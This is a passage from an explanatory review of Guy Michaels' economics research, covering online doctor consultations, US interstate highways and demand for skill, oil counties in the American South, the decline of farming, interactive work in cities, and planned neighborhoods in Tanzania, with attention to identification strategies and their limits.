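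The estimates would be biased if the nurses who favor online care also gave better advice. They apply only to patients for whom either choice was reasonable, not to those whom every nurse would send to a clinic.

In a later draft, Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels (2025) report that online consultations happened sooner and were shorter than in-person ones. Doctors made diagnoses, wrote prescriptions and referred patients to specialists at similar rates, and patients were about equally satisfied. In *How do online doctor consultations compare to in-person ones?*, a 2024 summary for general readers, they also reported that online patients were more likely to need an in-person follow-up but suffered no adverse medium-term effects. Online consultations therefore save doctors and clinics time at first, but the follow-ups use up some of it.

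How much money online care saves therefore depends on which patients get it, as Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels (2025) emphasized in *The doctor will see you now*. *How Virtual Consultations Differ From Face-To-Face*, a blog post about the research, reports that patients with more complex health problems were more likely to need further care after an online consultation. Sending them straight to a clinic could avoid paying for two consultations.

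Online care could also raise costs if its convenience leads people to see doctors more often. Lina Maria Ellegård, Gustav Kjellsson and Linn Mattisson studied this separately among young Swedish adults. According to *Online Doctors*, an AlphaGalileo press release about their study, 19- and 20-year-olds used more health care, but the total cost of producing it stayed about the same. Michaels dates the latest revision of his own study to July 2025 and lists another project on primary care, which adds Shan Huang as a co-author.

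## Cities, trade and natural resources: evidence from history and geography

In his studies of places, Michaels usually relies on natural experiments created by geography, such as a road that crosses a county on its way to somewhere else, or an oilfield that happens to lie under one group of farms and not another.

### Highways through rural counties

Economists disagree about whether trade helps or hurts less educated workers. According to a standard theory, the Heckscher-Ohlin model, trade raises demand for educated workers in regions that have many of them, because those regions sell goods that take education to make, and lowers it in regions that have few. Trade between countries is a poor test of this theory, because governments that open up to trade may also intervene in the labor market in other ways.

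In *The Effect of Trade on the Demand for Skill*, Michaels (2008) compared rural counties that the US Interstate Highway System crossed with rural counties that it missed. Construction began after Congress approved funding in 1956, and the network was mostly complete by 1975. Its planners wanted to connect large cities, serve national defense and reach the Canadian and Mexican borders, and the highways crossed many rural counties on the way.

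In an early draft, Michaels reports that trucking earnings and retail sales per person rose by about 7 to 10 percent more in the highway counties. He used these measures because there were no data on trade between counties. Rural interstates carried over 30 percent of the country's large combination truck traffic but only about 8 percent of its car traffic, and commuting between counties hardly changed. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the highways mainly as a cut in trade costs.

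Michaels measured demand for skill as the ratio of total wages paid to non-production workers in manufacturing, who had more education, to total wages paid to production workers. On average, highways did not change this ratio, but their effect varied with local education levels, in line with the theory. The ratio rose by about 7 percent in a county where about 35 percent of adults had finished high school by 1950, one standard deviation above the mean of 25 percent. His estimates imply that it fell by about 8 percent in a county one standard deviation below the mean.

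The main threat is that politicians may have steered the routes toward promising counties. Highway counties were already somewhat richer and growing faster before construction. Michaels therefore used two instruments. One was a highway plan from 1944, which predates many of the later changes to the routes. The other came from a map on which President Roosevelt had drawn three lines from north to south and three from east to west. Later plans kept this grid, so a county was more likely to get a highway if the nearest large city lay due north or due east than if it lay to the northeast. The instrument is

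z = |45 − |A|| / 45

where A is the angle in degrees between the direction to the city and an east–west line. It equals 1 if the city lies exactly along one of the grid's directions and 0 if it lies exactly on the diagonal.

When the 1944 plan is used as the instrument, the estimated effect in the better-educated county is about 6 percent instead of 7 and is no longer statistically significant. Estimates using the direction instrument are too imprecise to support any conclusion about skill. The timing is better evidence. Relative wages followed similar trends in highway counties and other counties from 1947 to 1967, diverged between 1967 and 1982 as the network neared completion, and did not diverge significantly further in the next decade.

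The theory also predicts that trade will move workers into industries that suit the local workforce, but Michaels found no significant evidence of this. His industry data were coarse, so he may have missed shifts within broad industries. In *Roads and Trade*, Duranton, Morrow and Turner did find that having more highways leads US cities to specialize in heavy goods, although it hardly changes the total value of their exports.

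### Oil under farmland

Some economists think natural resources can harm the places that have them, for instance because a resource industry pushes up wages and crowds out manufacturing. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, since a country may depend on raw materials because its other industries failed. In *The Long Term Consequences of Resource‐Based Specialisation* (2011), Michaels compared counties in and around the oil regions of the American South.

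In a 2007 draft, Michaels classed a county as oil-abundant if it lay above any part of an oilfield that originally held more than 100 million barrels. He compared these 171 counties with 604 others nearby. In 1890, before the major fields were discovered, the two groups had similar manufacturing wages and similar shares of people working in manufacturing. The table shows how they differed later.

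| Oil-abundant counties compared with the others | 1940 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, including oil (percentage points of employment) | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| Agriculture (percentage points of employment) | −7.9 | −1.9 |
| Manufacturing (percentage points of employment) | −0.2* | −4.2 |
| Adults with a high-school education (percentage points) | +2.5 | −1.3* |
| Median family income (1949 and 1989) | +31% | +6.5% |

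*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Oil at first replaced farming rather than manufacturing. As the whole region industrialized, manufacturing's share of jobs grew more slowly in the oil counties, but these counties had no fewer manufacturing jobs. Higher incomes attracted people, who probably bought more local goods. Education followed a similar path. Oil work required more schooling than the farm work it replaced, but less than many of the jobs that other counties added later. Michaels found no sign that oil made incomes more unequal.

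The comparison could mislead if oil counties had other advantages. They lie close together, and oil tends to occur near coasts. Adjusting for distance to the ocean and to navigable rivers made little difference. Comparing counties only within the same state made the effects smaller, but they remained significant around the middle of the century. The check for 1890 supports attributing the large income gap in 1949 to oil, but it is weaker support for 1989. Its margin of error for wages is about 10 percent, so a small, lasting advantage unrelated to oil could still explain the 6.5 percent gap in 1989.

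In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Caselli and Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that received oil revenue. Local governments reported spending much more, but living standards improved less than the extra spending would suggest.

### The move out of farming

The decline of farming also changed where Americans live. Most earlier research on population growth looked at cities, which left out places that never became one. Michaels, Rauch and Redding (2012), in *Urbanization and Structural Transformation*, instead used data from 1880 to 2000 on small areas, both rural and urban, most of which were towns and townships.

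In a 2010 draft, Michaels and colleagues report that areas with seven people per square kilometer in 1880 barely grew over the next 120 years, while the population of areas with 55 people per square kilometer more than tripled. Among denser areas, growth was largely unrelated to their 1880 density.

They explain this by what people did for a living in 1880. Farm productivity rose faster than demand for food, so the country needed fewer farmers, and thinly populated areas had few other jobs. A simplified version of their prediction for a place is

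population in 2000 ÷ population in 1880 ≈ f × F + (1 − f) × N

where f is the share of the place's workers in farming in 1880. F and N are the factors by which farm jobs and other jobs grew nationally. Suppose farm jobs fall by half and other jobs increase fivefold. A place with 90 percent farmers ends up with 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 times its original population, and a place with 50 percent farmers with 2.75 times. Michaels and colleagues found that a prediction of this kind could account for the pattern at intermediate densities, whereas geography explained little of it.

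Population density in 1880 was not the result of a historical accident, so this study depends more on ruling out other explanations. The denser places might have had better land or become suburbs. But the pattern also appeared among areas in the same county, among areas more than 170 kilometers from existing population centers, and in Brazil between 1970 and 2000. These checks make suburban growth and climate unlikely explanations. They cannot exclude every local advantage, such as a railway junction that attracted shops before 1880 and kept attracting people afterward.

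A place can lose people without becoming poorer. Eckert and Peters (2022), in *Spatial Structural Change*, note that farming's share of US employment fell from 50 to 25 percent between 1880 and 1920, yet wages rose fastest in farming regions. They argue that the shift out of farming hurts these regions, but that migration, trade and the spread of technology can more than offset the harm.

Towns can also remain in places that no longer suit them. In *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018), Michaels and Rauch found that medieval French towns stayed at Roman sites more often than British ones, because town life collapsed more completely in Britain after Rome fell. The British towns that developed later had better access to navigable water. In *Flooded Cities* (2020), Kocornik-Mina, McDermott, Michaels and Rauch used satellite images of night lights to show that economic activity returns to low-lying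 districts after large floods instead of moving to higher ground.

### What people do in cities

In *Task specialization in U.S. Cities from 1880 to 2000*, Michaels, Redding and Rauch (2019) developed a way to measure how work in cities has changed, using the verbs in job descriptions. They searched descriptions of more than 12,000 occupations for over 3,000 verbs and looked up the verbs' meanings in Roget's Thesaurus. They counted an occupation as interactive if its verbs fell under headings to do with thought, communication or dealing with other people.

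In 1880, metropolitan areas had a smaller share of workers in interactive occupations than other areas, even excluding farmers, but by 2000 they had a larger share. In a working paper first issued in 2013 and revised in 2017, Michaels and colleagues also show that denser metropolitan areas were more interactive than less dense ones in 2000, whereas density made little difference in 1880. The change happened within industries, so a shift from factories to offices does not fully explain it.

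They attribute this to telephones and better roads, which let firms split up their work. When communicating over a distance was expensive, a firm had to do everything in one place. Once it became cheaper, the firm could move production elsewhere and keep its managers and salespeople in a city, where they could easily meet others.

To test this, they compared the change in each county's jobs between 1880 and 1930 with its number of home telephones in 1935 and length of roads in 1931. Because telephones may have gone where people already did a lot of interactive work, they used a county's distance from hubs in AT&T's long-distance network as an instrument. For roads, they used General John Pershing's 1922 map of the routes that mattered for defending the coasts and borders. Counties where these instruments predicted more telephones and roads tended to shift further toward interactive work.

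Michaels and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. AT&T wanted to connect the whole country, but a good place for a telephone hub may also have been a good place for business. Measurement is also a problem, because the main job descriptions date from 1991 and a bookkeeper's tasks in 1880 were probably different. The researchers also ran the analysis with descriptions from 1939, but that is still almost 60 years after the data begin.

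### Planning neighborhoods before people arrive

The research in Tanzania is about whether a government can improve a neighborhood by laying it out before anyone builds there. In the 1970s and 1980s, the World Bank and the Tanzanian government carried out "Sites and Services" projects in seven cities. In 12 new neighborhoods on empty land, they marked out formal plots and put in water mains and mostly unpaved roads. People then paid a fee for a plot and built their own homes.

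In *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021) compared these neighborhoods with land just across the project boundary, which had also been empty. Economists call this a spatial regression discontinuity. If the land is otherwise similar on both sides, the project probably caused any sudden change in housing at the boundary.

By the 2010s, the planned neighborhoods had larger houses in more regular rows, with better access to electricity, roads and water. In the 2020 manuscript, Michaels and colleagues estimate that planning raised land values in Dar es Salaam by at least $75 to $100 per square meter of plot, at 2017 prices. The projects cost no more than $8 to $13 per square meter. The gain is about six times the cost or more, although this estimate relies on a model that infers land values from housing quality.

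The main concern is that people with more money may have chosen the planned areas and would have built better houses anywhere. To check this, the researchers compared houses that the same person owned inside and outside the planned areas. The difference in quality was up to a third smaller in this comparison, so differences between owners explain part of the result, but probably not most of it. The planned neighborhoods were also not just for the well-off, since about 45 percent of the adults there had no more than a primary education.

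The projects also brought roads and water to 12 existing slums. Decades later, housing in those areas was no better than in nearby areas or in slums that had received nothing, and sometimes worse. Their roads and water supply were no better either, which suggests that the original investments had deteriorated. This comparison is much weaker, because people already lived in these areas, which may have been worse to begin with.

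Michaels later joined a team that studied a newer project, "20,000 Plots". Between about 2000 and 2005, the Tanzanian government created more than 36,000 residential plots on the edges of Dar es Salaam, at a cost of about $1 per square meter. *Economics of Greenfield Urban Planning* (Henderson, Libano-Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) finds that the land is now worth roughly twice as much as land in nearby unplanned areas, and attributes this to secure property rights and better local roads. A policy brief, *Dynamics of greenfield development* (Henderson, Libano-Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), adds that such projects need a group of "pioneers" who are eager to settle early.

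The planners seem to have made many plots too large. When one plot is 1 percent larger than another, its price per square meter is about 0.5 percent lower. The researchers got nearly the same figure by comparing plots of different sizes on opposite sides of a road, where the surroundings are alike. So if an 800-square-meter plot sells for $8,000, or $10 per square meter, two 400-square-meter plots should sell for about $14.10 per square meter, or $11,300 together.

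This figure does not measure the effect of size alone, because larger plots attract richer and more educated owners. It also applies to a small change, such as splitting one plot, rather than to a different plan for the whole project. In simulations of the whole project, Henderson and colleagues found that still larger plots would maximize land values, while more small plots would maximize people's welfare and let more poor households in. The actual project largely excluded the poor, partly because the government sold the plots quickly to repay a loan. These results come from the October 2025 version, and Michaels lists a revision from August 2026.

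### Do the results apply elsewhere?

Some of the gains in these studies may be activity that moved from other places, as with the industry comparisons for robots. Michaels acknowledged that some trucking may have shifted into highway counties from other counties. Chandra and Thompson found in 2000 that highways helped the rural counties they crossed but hurt the ones next to them. Planned areas in Tanzania may attract some better-off households that would otherwise have improved another neighborhood.

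The oil study is hard to apply to countries for a different reason. Southern counties share a national government, and workers can move between them fairly easily. Comparing them helps test whether oil harms an economy by crowding out industry or schooling, but it doesn't show how oil might affect a weak or corrupt government. Michaels concluded that if resources do serious harm elsewhere, weak institutions are a likely reason, but comparing American counties cannot test that directly.

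The best evidence that a result holds more generally is finding it again in another setting. The population study was replicated in Brazil, and the two Tanzanian projects, about 30 years apart, both raised land values. Harari and Wong found that upgraded slums in Indonesia also did poorly in the long run. The highway result has less direct support. Michaels noted that his estimate was similar in size to one by Borjas, Freeman and Katz for US trade with poorer countries, but theirs is for relative wages, while his is for total wages, which also depend on how many people firms employ.

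The findings about telephones and roads may be the hardest to apply to newer technology. Both made it easier to move production out of cities while people who needed to meet stayed there. Online medical consultations replace in-person meetings, and a technology that does this widely could weaken the advantage cities gained in the twentieth century.
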